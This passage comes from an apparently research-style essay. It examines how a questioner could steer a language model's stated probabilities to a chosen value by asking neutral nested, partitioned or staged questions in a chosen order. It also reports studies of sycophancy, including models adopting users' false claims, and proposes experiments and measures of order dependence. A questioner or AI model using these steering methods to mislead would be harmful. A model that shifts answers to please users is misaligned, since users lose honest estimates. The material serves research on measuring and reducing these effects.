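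For a target of 42%, the formula gives (0.42 − 0.18) / 0.4, or 60%, so a single wider event at 60% has the same effect as the whole narrowing chain. For a target of 60%, it gives 105%, which is impossible. The reachable credences run from 18%, after an answer of 0%, to 58%, after an answer of 100%, an interval of width $w$.

Long chains could still help if answers about similar events have more influence than answers about distant ones. Suppose $w$ is 0.9 between neighbouring events, whose fresh-context credences differ by 2 points, and 0.1 between any others. Asking about the target straight after an event at 90% then gives only 36%, and asking about it after a single neighbour at 32% gives about 32%. But going from 90% to the target in 30 steps of 2 points each gives 47%. A landing by 2041 is so similar to a landing by 2040 that the model would normally give both nearly the same credence,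 so a questioner can get an inflated answer for 2041 only by first inflating the answers before it.

A long chain can also help if later answers must be consistent with earlier ones, as they must for the first answerer. Suppose an answerer drifts towards its last number but also stays consistent with its earlier answers. The questioner asks about a wide event and gets 90%, then asks about an event slightly narrower than the target, with a fresh-context credence of 25%. The drift raises that answer to 51%. The answerer's credence in the target then can't fall below 51%, however many other questions come first, because the target includes the narrower event. Without the consistency requirement, the effect would shrink by more than half with every question in between.

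### How realistic the drifting answerer is

In this illustration, $w$ equals the anchoring index, so a value of 0.4 is similar to what researchers have measured when a user supplies the number and the model doesn't know the answer. Nobody has measured $w$ for a model's own answers about nested events. It could be negative, like the coupling between most yes/no answers in some of the models in *Written Once, Read Differently*. If $w$ were −0.2, an answer of 90% would lower the target from 30% to 18%. A questioner who knew the sign could still steer the model by choosing the opposite starting point.

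The model may also combine numbers in another way. Farmer, Kochar and Lee (2026), in *Empirical Characterization of Inference-Time Elicited Probability Transformations in Large Language Models*, asked models including GPT-5.2 for probabilities before and after showing them evidence. A formula that adds logarithms accounted for about 76% of the variation in the later answers. They tested evidence, not question order, but if a model's own answers work similarly, the mixing would take place in log-odds:

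$$\ln\frac{x_k}{1 - x_k} = (1 - w)\,\ln\frac{q_k}{1 - q_k} + w\,\ln\frac{x_{k-1}}{1 - x_{k-1}}$$

With $w$ still at 0.4, the narrowing chain ends at 43%, almost as before, and the jump from 90% gives 59% instead of 54%. The difference is much larger when the previous answer is extreme. An answer of 99.9% moves the target to about 90%, compared with 58% under simple mixing. If real models behave like this, a questioner would do best to begin with a question whose answer is almost certain, such as whether any spacecraft will reach Mars by 2100. A model that treats a near-certainty as irrelevant to the target would move much less.

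### Asking for the parts first

A questioner can also ask about separate parts of the target. Suppose the answerer would put a Mars landing by 2040 at 30% if asked directly. The questioner first asks how likely it is that the first landing will happen by 2040 and be made by a spacecraft operated by the US government, then asks the same about another government and a private company. The answers are 20%, 15% and 15%. The three cases cover every possible landing by 2040 and exclude each other, so the only coherent answer for a landing by 2040 is now the sum, 50%.

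None of the parts exceeds 30%, so no single part contradicts the target. A check for reversed pairs would miss the problem, but the three answers together leave only one coherent value. This method is stronger than a chain of nested events for an answerer that refuses to contradict itself, since only the highest answer for a narrower event matters in a chain.

The same method can lower a credence. The questioner splits the failure to land into cases, such as no suitable rocket by 2040, a suitable rocket but no money for a crewed mission, and a funded mission that fails or arrives late. If the answers add up to 85%, only 15% remains for a landing.

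Whether listing parts raises or lowers the total depends on the system. Jev's probabilities for three exclusive labels added up to more than 100% for 159 of the 160 texts that Li and colleagues used. Qwen's token probabilities added up to less than 100% for 132 of the texts, so listing parts would tend to lower the total. Because these errors are consistent, a questioner could learn the direction from a few trials and rely on it afterwards.

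Some models might not accept the total that follows from their own numbers. The closest evidence is Vitali and Banaji's doctor and nurse experiment, in which Claude always drew the conclusion that followed from its earlier answer, but GPT-4o did not.

### Splitting an event into stages

To make an event look unlikely, a questioner can divide it into stages and ask how likely each one is, given that the earlier ones have succeeded. The probability of the whole is then the product:

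$$P(S_1 \cap \dots \cap S_n) = P(S_1)\,P(S_2 \mid S_1)\cdots P(S_n \mid S_1 \cap \dots \cap S_{n-1})$$

These questions define a chain of nested events, because passing the first two stages implies passing the first. An answerer that gives 80% at each of seven stages is committed to a credence of 0.8⁷, or 21%, in passing all seven. If its fresh-context credence in passing all seven was 30%, it needed to answer about 84% at each stage to match that. Small errors at each stage compound into a large error in the total. Seven answers of 70% give 8%, and seven of 90% give 48%.

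Eliezer Yudkowsky warned against this form of argument in *The Multiple Stage Fallacy*. His main example was the statistician Nate Silver's August 2015 estimate that Donald Trump had a 2% chance of winning the Republican presidential nomination. Silver listed six hurdles and gave Trump a 50% chance of clearing each. After Trump had cleared four, Silver's method implied a 25% chance of clearing the last two. Prediction markets put his chance at 74%, and he went on to win the nomination.

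Yudkowsky describes three errors. The first is judging each stage without imagining how different the world would look if all the earlier stages had succeeded. A candidate who has won four rounds is probably stronger than anyone thought at the start. The second is overlooking other routes to the same outcome. The third is avoiding extreme probabilities, which lets a sceptic drive almost any overall probability towards zero by adding enough stages.

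The first error is to give 80% to each of seven stages without assuming that the earlier ones succeeded. By de Finetti's theorem, the coherent range for all seven together is then 0% to 80%, so 21% is only one of many coherent values, and an answerer that knows this can stay at 30%. The second error makes 21% a minimum rather than an estimate, because if the outcome can also come about in other ways, 21% is the probability of only one of them.

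Yudkowsky's other example was Jeff Kaufman's estimate of the chance that cryonics (freezing people after death in the hope of reviving them) will work. Kaufman replied in *Multiple Stage Fallacy?* (jefftk, 2016) that he had made each probability conditional on the earlier steps and saw only one realistic route to revival. He accepted that it is hard to imagine fully how surprising a run of successes would be. But he defended the method in general, because it makes a forecaster think through each step and because businesses use it with fair success to predict how many website visitors will become customers. A commenter on Yudkowsky's post quotes a participant in the Good Judgment Project, a forecasting tournament, who said that its top forecasters used the method all the time.

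Forecasting in stages also scored better in one small test with a language model. niplav (2024) asked GPT-4 to forecast 100 questions from the forecasting site Metaculus that resolved after its training. In one version the model gave only a number, and in the other it listed the necessary stages and multiplied their conditional probabilities. The average logarithmic score, for which 0 is perfect, was −0.439 for direct answers and −0.206 for staged ones. niplav had expected the staged forecasts to do worse, and still thinks stages push probabilities towards zero, but suspects that the extra thinking more than compensates.

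That is a plausible reading, because only the staged version let the model reason before answering. If most of the events didn't happen, a push towards zero would also have improved the score by itself. GPT-4 chose its own stages, whereas a hostile questioner would choose both the stages and their number, which is the misuse Yudkowsky describes under his third error.

Splitting a question into stages can also raise a credence. *disjunctive arguments can be a reverse multiple stage* concerns events that can happen in any of several ways. A questioner could list seven Mars programmes and ask how likely each is to fail, given that those before it have failed. If each answer is 80%, the chance that all seven fail is 21%, so the chance that at least one succeeds is 79%.

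### What limits steering

Both imaginary answerers treat their earlier answers as permanent, but a real model can revise its own. If it has given the hurricane 40% and then judges the flood at 30%, it must change at least one of them to be coherent, but not necessarily the flood. It could lower the hurricane to 30%, or move both to 35%, which minimizes the sum of the squared changes.

If the model revises its credences for all three events together, the same rule brings each of them to 30%. The vivid description had pushed one answer up and the bland one had pushed another down, and the two errors cancel. The target returns to its fresh-context credence whatever the order of the questions. The errors cancel exactly only because the invented numbers are symmetrical, but a model that revises all its answers together would give the same result in any order, provided it still had access to its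 original judgements and not just its adjusted answers.

Andrews and Sarkar found that a model's answers can be more coherent when related questions appear together. *Recovering Event Probabilities from Large Language Model Embeddings via Axiomatic Constraints* (2025) describes a similar test with dice. When a Gemma model reasoned about an event and its opposite in the same prompt, its two probabilities almost always added up to 100% and were closer to the true probabilities than when it answered the two questions separately.

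A model that is asked one question at a time could gain the same advantage by thinking of the related events itself, but longer reasoning alone may not be enough. In *The Long Road to the Same Answer* (2026), no amount of extra deliberation reduced anchoring. An instruction to restate every number in the prompt before answering slightly reduced it on all five test items, but the result fell just short of statistical significance.

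Knowledge also limits steering, so forecasts should be easier to move than facts. But a high probability doesn't by itself show that a belief is firm. Dies and colleagues measured the stability of each belief by taking the other statements a model didn't reject and counting how many would leave the belief in place if the model assumed them to be true. They then challenged the models repeatedly in conversation. Among beliefs with similar probabilities, the less stable ones moved more on average in 83% of the combinations of model and subject. This shows which beliefs are likely to be vulnerable, but repeated challenges are more forceful than neutral questions, so it doesn't show how far questions alone could move them.

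### The experiment nobody has published

No one appears to have published an experiment that uses nested questions to try to bring a model's credence to a chosen value. Filbry and colleagues' materials come closest, but their nested series tested coherence, not the effect of order. In *Do LLMs have core beliefs?*, Sokol, Ganapini and Chawla (2026) deliberately got some models to abandon well-established facts, in certain cases by using the models' earlier concessions against them. But they used false claims and explicit pressure, so their results don't show what a questioner could do without asserting anything.

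A direct experiment would start with unresolved forecasting questions on which models are unsure. For each target, the researchers would write several wider and narrower events, and average many fresh conversations to get a credence for each. They would then ask about one of these events before the target. The two imaginary answerers give different predictions for a target at 30%:

| Event asked about first | Answerer that changes as little as possible | Answerer that drifts, $w$ = 0.4 |
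|---|---|---|
| Wider, at 90% | 30% | 54% |
| Narrower, at 5% | 30% | 20% |
| Wider, at 20% | 20% | 26% |
| Narrower, at 40% | 40% | 34% |

The drifting answerer contradicts itself in the last two rows, which would be another way to tell the two apart. A real model might combine the two patterns, or revise its first answer and follow neither.

The second half of the experiment would test whether a program can bring the credence for each target to a value set in advance, say 15 points above or below the fresh-context credence, by asking at most four earlier questions. The questions couldn't contain suggested probabilities, news or hints about the asker's opinion, and people who didn't know the aim would check them. The program would choose its questions using one set of conversations and test them in new ones, so that lucky answers in the first set couldn't inflate the result. Other conversations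 would begin with the same number of unrelated questions, to check whether any conversation of that length shifts the answer.

If the final credences were closer to the chosen values than to the fresh-context credences, the questioner would have succeeded. The researchers could then remove all but the last of the earlier questions. If the effect stayed the same size, the questioner would need only one well-chosen question.

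## How does steering by questions differ from sycophancy?

Even if that experiment succeeded, it would not show why the credence moved. Many people would call the result sycophancy, in which a model shifts its answers towards what the user appears to believe or want, beyond what the evidence supports. For example, a model that would otherwise give a Mars landing by 2040 a 25% chance might give it 45% when a user writes "I'm sure we'll be there by 2040."

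The usual explanation for sycophancy is that developers train models on human approval. People compare answers and pick the ones they prefer, a second model learns to predict their choices, and the developer trains the language model to produce answers that the second model rates highly. *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?* (Shapira, Cheng and Orgad, 2026) summarises earlier work reporting that people prefer answers that affirm the user and that these rating models score such answers higher. Training therefore rewards agreement, even with false claims.

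A questioner who asks about 2100 and then about 2040 gives the model no opinion to agree with. If the answer about 2040 still shifts, there are at least three possible causes:

- The model infers from the questions what the asker believes or hopes, and moves its answer towards that.
- The model treats the questions as evidence about Mars, perhaps because someone who asks about 2032 may have heard of a mission planned for that year.
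- The model keeps to its own earlier answers (self-commitment).

Of the three, only moving towards the asker's apparent view is sycophancy in the usual sense. The other two could happen in a model with no tendency to please.

### False claims from users and from professors

Shapira and colleagues argue that much of what researchers call factual sycophancy is a fault in how models use evidence. Models revise their answers in response to information in the conversation, a process the team calls in-context updating. This is usually helpful, but models sometimes give an unsupported claim too much weight.

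One experiment took multiple-choice questions that four models (Claude Opus 5, Claude Sonnet 5, GPT-5.6 Luna and GPT-5.6 Terra) had answered correctly, and added a sentence to each in favour of a wrong answer. The supposed source of that sentence varied between the user ("I believe the answer is C"), a friend of the user, a professor, a textbook, several independent experts and a lookup tool.

The user's claim changed the models' answers more often than the friend's did, but credible sources changed them far more often than the user did. The models also followed a source more often as its stated accuracy rose from 20% to 50% to 90%. When the user and a more trustworthy source backed different wrong answers, models that changed their answer usually sided with the source. If pleasing the user were the main cause, they should have usually sided with the user.

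People have less reason to flatter someone who won't hear it. Shapira and colleagues therefore told the models either that the user would see the answer and could reply, or that only an independent grader would see it. The user's false claim had about the same effect in both cases. The models used this information in a separate decision where the best choice depended on who would receive the response, so they hadn't simply overlooked it.

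This is good evidence against flattery aimed at a particular reader, but weaker evidence against the usual explanation, because training on approval could leave a model with a habit of agreeing no matter who is reading. The researchers also told the models in both cases that only factual correctness counted, which may have weakened any tendency to please.

Another test compared how often a model adopted an answer from the user with how often it adopted one from a source described as reliable. For half the questions, the model's initial answer was wrong and the suggested answer was correct.

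| | Adopted the user's answer | Adopted the reliable source's answer |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 21% | 27% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 78% | 98% |

A test that measured only deference to users would make Opus 5 look much better than Sonnet 5. But Opus 5 also did not adopt the reliable source's answer in 73% of cases, including some in which its own answer was wrong. Shapira and colleagues acknowledge that it may just hold its first answers more firmly, so they also looked at changes within individual models. Instructions not to defer to the user also made models less likely to follow reliable sources, which the instructions didn't mention. Across the four models, the reduction in deference to users and the reduction in following reliable sources had a correlation of 0.87.

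### Removing a thousand weights

To find out whether deference and useful updating share a mechanism, Shapira and colleagues altered two small open-weight models, Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B. They collected 512 examples per model in which it had given in to the user, and estimated how much each weight contributed. If $\ell$ is the model's loss on a response, which is higher the less likely the response is, then setting a weight $w$ to zero changes the loss by about

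$$-w\,\frac{\partial \ell}{\partial w}$$

A large positive score means that removing the weight should make the model less likely to give in. Of the model's billions of weights, they protected those that mattered most for ordinary answers, then set the 1,000 highest-scoring of the rest to zero.

After the pruning, Llama gave in 38% of the time on new questions instead of 57%, and Qwen 29% instead of 51%. Removing 1,000 random weights of similar size had almost no effect. The models largely kept their general abilities, but they also became less responsive to reliable sources, which had played no part in choosing the weights to remove. When Llama was wrong and a reliable source gave the right answer, the source raised that answer's log-odds by 6.1 before the pruning and by only 2.9 afterward.

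The two mechanisms overlap only partly. When the researchers selected 1,000 weights again using only examples with reliable sources, about a third matched the original selection. By comparison, repeating the original selection with fresh examples reproduced 70 to 85% of the weights.

The details also suggest limits to the argument. In Llama, pruning cut the effect of a named answer by 35 to 53%, but the effect of a doubt ("I don't think B is correct") by only 11 to 17%. The removed weights may mostly help the model adopt an answer that someone has named, and a neutral question doesn't name one. In the original models, statements such as "I really want the answer to be B" changed Llama's answer 58% of the time and Qwen's 74%. Wanting an answer to be true isn't evidence that it is, so this looks like sycophancy in the usual sense, at least in these two older models.

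### Measuring the excess

Judging whether a model gives an opinion too much weight requires a standard for the right weight. Atwell, Heydari and colleagues (2025) derive one from the model's own probabilities in *BASIL*. They asked models how likely an outcome was, then how likely a piece of evidence would be if the outcome happened and if it didn't. Bayes' rule turns these three numbers into the probability the model should give the outcome once it has the evidence.

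The questions concerned how a conversation would end, whether an act was moral and whether it was socially acceptable. The models gave their updated probability in three versions of the prompt. One contained no opinion, one said that a named person believed the outcome would occur, and one replaced that person with "I". Comparing the last two separates the effect of the user from that of an opinion as such. These are the average shifts in log-odds for four of the models:

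| | Adding a named person's belief | Changing the named person to "I" |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.08 | 0.07 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 0.32 | 0.08 |
| Mistral 7B | 0.26 | 0.35 |
| Llama-3.2-1B | −0.04 | 1.16 |

From a starting point of 50%, a shift of 0.08 adds 2 percentage points and a shift of 1.16 adds 26. The user-specific effect was therefore large in the smallest model and small in the two commercial ones. The comparison isn't perfect. Atwell and colleagues point out that quoting only one person's opinion may hint at what the user thinks. A model might also reasonably assume that the user knows more about the case than a stranger does.

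They also found that social pressure can improve an answer by accident. Suppose a model's own numbers imply 70%, but it has updated too little and says 60%. A user who writes "I believe it will happen" might push it to 68%, which is closer to 70% even though the user gave no reason. Where GPT-4o-mini had updated too little, the user's opinion reduced its typical error by about 10 percentage points. Where it had updated too much, the error rose by about the same amount. Only the rise was inevitable, because pushing up an estimate that is already too high always makes it worse, while pushing up one that is too low can overshoot.

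The same could happen with questions. Even if a chosen sequence moves a credence closer to the truth, the questions may not have given the model a good reason to change it.

### Deference before approval training

If training on approval created sycophancy, models should show little of it before that training begins. *The Development of Sycophancy in Language Models* (Huang and Cai, 2026) tested this on 741 saved versions of 30 open models, ranging from early pretraining, when a model learns to predict text, to the released products.

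In one of Huang and Cai's cases, a narrator bakes peanuts into cookies for a friend with a deadly allergy. The researchers inserted a first verdict, either "wrong" or "acceptable", as if the model had given it. The user then gave an opinion, challenged the answer or made a neutral remark, and the model gave a second verdict. The researchers ran every case with both inserted verdicts and with the two possible answers listed in both orders. They averaged the results over the two orders so that a tendency to pick the first option would not be mistaken for giving in to pressure.

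This design separates deference to the user from commitment to an earlier answer. Let $P(r,u)$ be the probability that the second verdict is "wrong" when the inserted verdict is $r$ and the user argues for $u$, with W for wrong and A for acceptable. Deference $\delta$ and commitment $\kappa$ are then

$$\delta = \tfrac14\,[P(W,W) + P(A,W) - P(W,A) - P(A,A)]$$

$$\kappa = \tfrac14\,[P(W,W) + P(W,A) - P(A,W) - P(A,A)]$$

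Deference is high when the second verdict follows the user whatever the model said first. Commitment is high when it follows the first verdict whatever the user says. If $\kappa_n$ is commitment after a neutral remark, the extra chance that an opposing opinion makes the model abandon its verdict is

$$S = \delta - (\kappa - \kappa_n)$$

In OLMo-3 7B at the end of pretraining, $S$ was 0.54 and $\delta$ was 0.42. The user's opinion moved the model toward that opinion and also weakened its commitment to its first verdict, which accounts for the remaining 0.12 of $S$.

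The developers had not yet trained that version on approval. Its $S$ had jumped from 0.24 to 0.59 within 2,000 training steps when they added texts containing instructions, which may teach agreement by example. Most of the models already gave in to users before post-training, the stage that includes approval training. From then until release, $S$ typically rose or fell by 0.11, depending on the model. Apertus v1 8B was an exception, as its $S$ rose from 0.10 to 0.27 when it learned to imitate example answers. However, Huang and Cai cite another study in which models rarely gave up their own correct answers under a bare challenge before post-training, so the question isn't settled.

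Post-training had more influence on which questions a model could be swayed on. In the peanut case, an opposing opinion raised the chance that Hermes-3 would abandon its verdict from 12% to 94%. For Meta's own model, built on the same pretrained Llama, the chance rose from 49% to 60%. If vulnerability to question order varies in the same way, a questioner who knows where one model is easily swayed can't assume that a closely related model is vulnerable in the same places.

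### An experiment to separate the causes

Huang and Cai ask the model the same question twice, and the first verdict always appears as the model's own. To find the cause of a shift between nested events, researchers could independently vary whether the model knows what the asker wants and whose earlier answers are in the conversation.

Each conversation would contain a 90% estimate for a Mars landing by 2100, followed by a question about the chance of one by 2040. The estimate would appear as the model's own earlier answer in half of the conversations, and as another forecaster's, quoted by the user, in the rest. In half of each group, the user would also say they hope for a landing by 2040. The user should express a hope rather than a belief, because a model could reasonably treat a belief as evidence.

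Suppose the credence for 2040 rises above its fresh-context value by these invented amounts:

| | Preference hidden | Preference revealed |
|---|---|---|
| Model's own earlier answer | 12 points | 16 points |
| Another forecaster's answer | 4 points | 8 points |

Revealing the questioner's preference adds 4 points in both rows, which is the effect of sycophancy. Making the earlier answer the model's own adds 8 points in both columns, which is the effect of self-commitment. When the preference is hidden and the answer is someone else's, the remaining 4 points come from the model treating the question or the estimate as evidence, or from anchoring on the number. Someone who steers with neutral questions produces the 12-point shift in the top left, none of which comes from sycophancy in this example.

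Real results would probably be messier, because the numbers in the bottom row depend on how much weight the model gives the other forecaster. *Claim Framing as a Driver of LLM Sycophancy* (2026) compared ways of presenting an opinion to 14 models. Opinions that the user presented as shared with the model ("we think") had the most influence, and those attributed to another AI had the least. If the other forecaster were an AI, the numbers in the bottom row might be too low, which would make self-commitment look stronger than it is. Researchers could vary the description of the forecaster to see how much this matters.

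The effects might also not be additive, since a user's hope could have more influence when the model's earlier answer already points in the same direction. The experiment should therefore include users who hope that nobody lands, and a lower estimate for 2100.

To isolate what the model infers from the choice of questions, an experimenter could truthfully tell it in some conversations that a program drew the questions at random from a list. This serves the same purpose as Tversky and Kahneman's wheel of fortune. If a shift in the model's credences disappears in these conversations, it came from an inference about why the user was asking.

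### Can a question be free of opinion?

One objection is that every question hints at the asker's view. If so, the model is always responding to an opinion, and steering by questions is just sycophancy toward users who imply their opinions rather than state them.

Some questions carry an opinion. Parikh (2026), in *This Is a Good Paper, Right?*, asked 106 models yes-or-no questions about everyday choices, such as whether to name a cat Luna or Willow, and tested both options so that a preference for one name would cancel out. On average, models said yes to "Is Willow the better choice?" 48% of the time. They said yes to "Willow is the better choice, right?" 41% of the time and to "Willow is the better choice, maybe?" 68% of the time.

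The fall after "right?" came mainly from newer models. GPT-3.5 Turbo agreed 4 points more often with "right?" than with the plain question, whereas GPT-6.1 Sol agreed 28 points less often. But "I've settled on Willow. Is it the better choice?", which reveals the same preference, raised agreement in 105 of the 106 models, and by 24 points on average. The newer models therefore seem to resist the "right?" phrasing rather than the user's opinion. Parikh warns that a "no" could be a refusal to choose, and that the effect of "right?" depends on how the neutral question is worded.

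Questions differ in how strongly they express an opinion. *Evaluating Reasoning Models for Queries with Presuppositions* (2026) grades them from neutral ones, such as "Is it true that...?", through ones that begin "I am inclined to believe that...", to stronger forms. Neutral questions can produce almost no sycophancy. In *Ask Don't Tell*, Dubois, Ududec and colleagues (2026) gave GPT-4o, GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 the same debatable claims as questions and as statements. Responses to the questions scored close to zero for sycophancy, while those to the statements scored 24 percentage points higher. Part of this gap is unsurprising, because the score counted flattery and excessive agreement, and a plain question offers little to agree with. The low score for questions doesn't show that they left the models' probabilities unchanged.

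A better way to answer the objection is to keep the questions the same and change only the model's first answer. Armstrong did this in *Written Once, Read Differently*, and the second answer still depended on whether the first was "yes" or "no". Any opinion in the questions was the same both times, so the difference can't be explained by what the asker seemed to want.

The objection is right about some sequences, though. A user who asks about one failed rocket after another sounds like a sceptic, even if each question is neutral on its own. If a model lowers its credence to suit that user, it is being sycophantic, and the user has also steered it by questions. Sycophancy is therefore one of the reasons a questioner's steering might work.

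### What each cause implies for a remedy

If sycophancy causes the shift in a model's credences, hiding the user's opinion from the model helps. Dubois and colleagues had a model rewrite each statement as a question before answering it, which reduced sycophancy more than instructing the model not to be sycophantic. *SWAYed by False Premises* (2026) reports that such an instruction can make sycophancy worse. But rewriting statements as questions doesn't prevent steering by someone who already asks neutral questions.

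If the model treats questions as evidence, it needs to judge better how much weight to give them, not ignore them, because some questions do convey facts. *SWAYed by False Premises* notes that a model that ignored everything users said would score well on its measure of sycophancy without being useful. *Pressure, What Pressure?* (Mohsin, Bilal and colleagues, 2026) therefore treats resistance to pressure and responsiveness to evidence as separate training goals.

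If the cause is self-commitment, hiding the user's views won't help, because the influence comes from the model's own answers. Asking each question in a new conversation would remove that influence, and having the model revise its related answers together might too.

Training a model to stand firm against users could make self-commitment worse. A model can pass a test of resistance to disagreement by refusing to change its earlier answers, and a questioner who never disagrees can exploit that refusal. In the flood example, the answerer could return to 30% for the flood only by taking back its 40% for the hurricane. It is less likely to do that the more strongly it was trained to stand by its answers.

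## How can dependence on the route be measured?

To test whether any of these remedies works, a researcher needs to measure how much a model's credence depends on the earlier questions. Comparing two conversations isn't enough. If a model answers 35% after one sequence and 12% after another, the order of the questions may have caused the difference, or the model's answers may vary even when the order stays the same.

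### Setting up the test

Suppose the target event is a Mars landing by 2040. The researcher chooses a fixed set of questions to ask first, such as the chances of a landing by 2032, by 2060 and by 2100, and checks that none of them supplies facts or hints at the asker's hopes. In each conversation, the researcher asks all three in one of the six possible orders, then asks about 2040. The researcher runs each order many times, and also asks about 2040 alone in a separate batch of new conversations to get the fresh-context credence.

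Because every order contains the same questions, a difference between orders is harder to justify than a difference from the fresh-context credence.

Each repetition has to be a whole new conversation. If the researcher kept one set of earlier answers and resampled only the last one, an unusual earlier answer of "95%" for 2100 would influence every resampled answer and look like an effect of the order.

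A researcher should also ask the question about 2040 only once per conversation. Asking it after every step would show how the credence develops, but would give the model extra answers to stay consistent with. *Don't Ask* (2026) describes a related problem with models' numeric ratings of their own states, such as wellbeing or focus. Asking for a rating shifted the internal state it was meant to measure, by a similar amount whatever the question was about. The researcher can instead track the credence by stopping different conversations at different points and asking the question there.

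### Three measures

Let $\bar{x}_k$ be the average answer about the target after order $k$, with $K$ orders and $n$ conversations for each. Let $\bar{x}_0$ be the fresh-context credence. The mean shift is

$$\text{mean shift} = \frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K}\bar{x}_k - \bar{x}_0$$

The average change in credence across all orders shows whether asking the earlier questions raises or lowers the answer on average. It can be zero even when the order matters a lot, for instance if three orders raise the credence by 10 points and the other three lower it by 10.

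The order variance detects such differences:

$$V = \frac{1}{K-1}\sum_{k=1}^{K}(\bar{x}_k - \bar{x})^2 - \frac{s^2}{n}$$

Here $\bar{x}$ is the average over all the orders, and $s^2$ is the average variance of the answers within an order. The first term measures how far apart the orders' averages are. Some of that spread is due to chance, because averages of $n$ random answers differ even if the order has no effect. Chance contributes $s^2/n$ on average, so the formula subtracts it. The square root of $V$ is the typical size of the order effect in percentage points.

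The order variance describes what happens to users who ask the questions in no particular order. For someone who is trying to steer the model, the relevant measure is the reachable interval:

$$\Big[\min_{h \in H} c(E \mid h),\;\; \max_{h \in H} c(E \mid h)\Big]$$

$H$ is the set of permitted conversations, which can differ in their questions as well as in the order of those questions. There are usually too many to try, so a program searches for the most extreme ones. It might find a wider interval because it searches better or just by chance. If the program tries 24 orders and measures each average with a standard error of 2 points, the highest and lowest averages will typically be about 8 points apart even if the order has no effect. The researcher should therefore run new conversations with the two sequences that gave the highest and lowest averages, and report only the new results.

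### Telling an order effect from noise

Here are invented results for two models, A and B, with the same averages. Each order has ten conversations. The fresh-context credence is 25% for both models, based on 60 conversations each.

| Earlier questions, in order | Average answer for 2040 |
|---|---|
| 2100, 2060, 2032 | 22% |
| 2060, 2100, 2032 | 24% |
| 2032, 2100, 2060 | 27% |
| 2100, 2032, 2060 | 29% |
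| 2060, 2032, 2100 | 31% |
| 2032, 2060, 2100 | 35% |

The overall average is 28%, so the mean shift is 3 points. The variance of the six averages is 22.4. The models differ only in how much their answers vary within an order:

| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Standard deviation within an order | 5 points | 15 points |
| Variance expected from chance, $s^2/n$ | 25/10 = 2.5 | 225/10 = 22.5 |
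| Order variance, $V$ | 19.9 | −0.1 |
| Typical order effect, $\sqrt{V}$ | 4.5 points | none detected |

The researcher could check this by shuffling each model's 60 answers among the six orders many times. For model B, about four shuffles in ten would produce a spread at least as large as the observed one, compared with fewer than one in 10,000 for model A. The mean shift is also convincing only for model A, where it is more than three standard errors, compared with about one for model B.

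Model A's answers are lowest when the last question before the target is about 2032 and highest when it is about 2100, which is consistent with the model drifting towards its last answer. Model B might do the same, but ten conversations per order are too few to tell. With 100 conversations per order, chance would contribute only 2.25 to the variance, and an effect as large as model A's would be easy to distinguish from chance.

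Averages can hide a problem, though. *Do "True" and "False" Add Up to One?* (Imel and Qi, 2026) gives the example of a model that answers 20% or 80% at random, both for a claim and for its opposite. The two averages are 50%, so they add up to 100% as they should, but the sum of two individual answers is off by 30 points on average. A model might also always answer 50% after one order and answer 20% or 80% at random after another. The order variance would be zero, yet users would see very different answers. A researcher should therefore compare the full spread of answers as well as the averages.

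A study can also compare the order effect with the effect of rewording the question. If reordering the questions changes an answer no more than rewording does, the model may just be sensitive to any change in its input. When Imel and Qi tested three small models, the mismatch between a claim and its opposite was two to ten times as large as the change from a paraphrase. Vitali and Banaji found a clearer separation in their doctor and nurse experiment, where question order changed both models' final probabilities but a change in the scenario's wording had no detectable effect.

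### A test that copying can pass

Psychologists have a test for yes/no questions that needs no fresh-context baseline. It compares how often people give different answers to two questions, A and B, in each order:

$$q = P_{AB}(\text{answers differ}) - P_{BA}(\text{answers differ})$$

The QQ ("quantum question") equality states that $q$ is zero. It follows from a model of judgement in which answering one question changes the state of mind that produces the next answer. The model uses the mathematics of quantum theory but doesn't require the brain to be a quantum system.

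*Auditing Question-Order Effects in Large Language Models with the QQ Equality* (Kang, 2026) reports that in the Clinton and Gore poll, 22.1% of people gave different answers to the two questions in one order and 22.5% in the other. The shares were almost equal even though the order changed each man's rating by 7 or 8 points. According to Inside Science, the equality also held in other national surveys, most of them by the Pew Research Center, whenever one question immediately followed the other.

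But a much simpler process also satisfies the equality, as Kang proves. Suppose that people repeat their first answer with probability $r$ and otherwise answer the second question as if nobody had asked the first. If $p_A$ and $p_B$ are the chances of "yes" when each question comes first, then

$$P(\text{yes to B, asked second}) = (1-r)\,p_B + r\,p_A$$

$$P(\text{answers differ}) = (1-r)\,\big[p_A(1-p_B) + p_B(1-p_A)\big]$$

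Swapping A and B leaves the second formula unchanged, so $q$ is exactly zero however large $r$ is. With $r$ at 0.4 and the poll's first-position ratings of 50% for Clinton and 68% for Gore, the first formula gives second-position ratings of 57% for Clinton and 61% for Gore, compared with actual ratings of 57% and 60%. Copying alone would lead 30% of people to give different answers to the two questions, but only about 22% did, so copying can't be the whole explanation.

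The first formula also describes the answerer that drifts towards its last answer, with $r$ in place of $w$. A model could therefore be easy to steer and still satisfy the QQ equality exactly.

### When the answers are almost certain

Kang applied the test to Qwen3-4B-Instruct-2507, one of the models in *Written Once, Read Differently*. He used 18 pairs of questions, ten of them from real surveys. For each pair, he recorded the model's probabilities for the two answers to the first question, inserted each answer in turn as the model's own, and recorded the probabilities for the second question. He then repeated this with the questions in the opposite order.

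The equality failed for 13 pairs and held for five, but these results give little evidence about why the model answered as it did. Kang calls 17 of the 18 pairs saturated, meaning that the model was more than 99% sure of its answer at most of the points where he measured it. When he told the model to answer as a survey respondent from a particular year, seven of the eight pairs he could test this way were still saturated.

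When the order of the questions changes, a saturated answer can either stay the same or flip completely. If both answers stay the same, $q$ is zero whatever process produced them. If one flips, $q$ may jump to nearly 1 or −1. Saturated answers therefore don't provide the intermediate values that could distinguish copying from other explanations.

The answer labels also affected the results. For 13 of the pairs, the model had to answer with the letter A or B. Kang counterbalanced the letters by running each pair twice, swapping them the second time. The swap shouldn't affect a model that responds only to the meaning of the options, but for four pairs it changed the conclusion about whether the equality held. For the Clinton and Gore questions, $q$ was −0.56 with one assignment and 0.92 with the other, so the average of 0.18 describes neither result.

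To avoid saturation when measuring stated credences, the researcher should choose targets whose fresh-context credence is well away from 0% and 100%. A low order variance for an event at 99% is not evidence of a low order variance for one at 40%. The equivalent of swapping the labels is to ask half of the time how likely it is that people will *not* land on Mars by 2040, and subtract the answer from 100%. A general preference for high numbers then raises half of the results and lowers the other half. The researcher should also report the two halves separately, because they may differ a lot. In Imel and Qi's simulations, Qwen3-4B's probabilities for a claim and its opposite added up to 118% on average.

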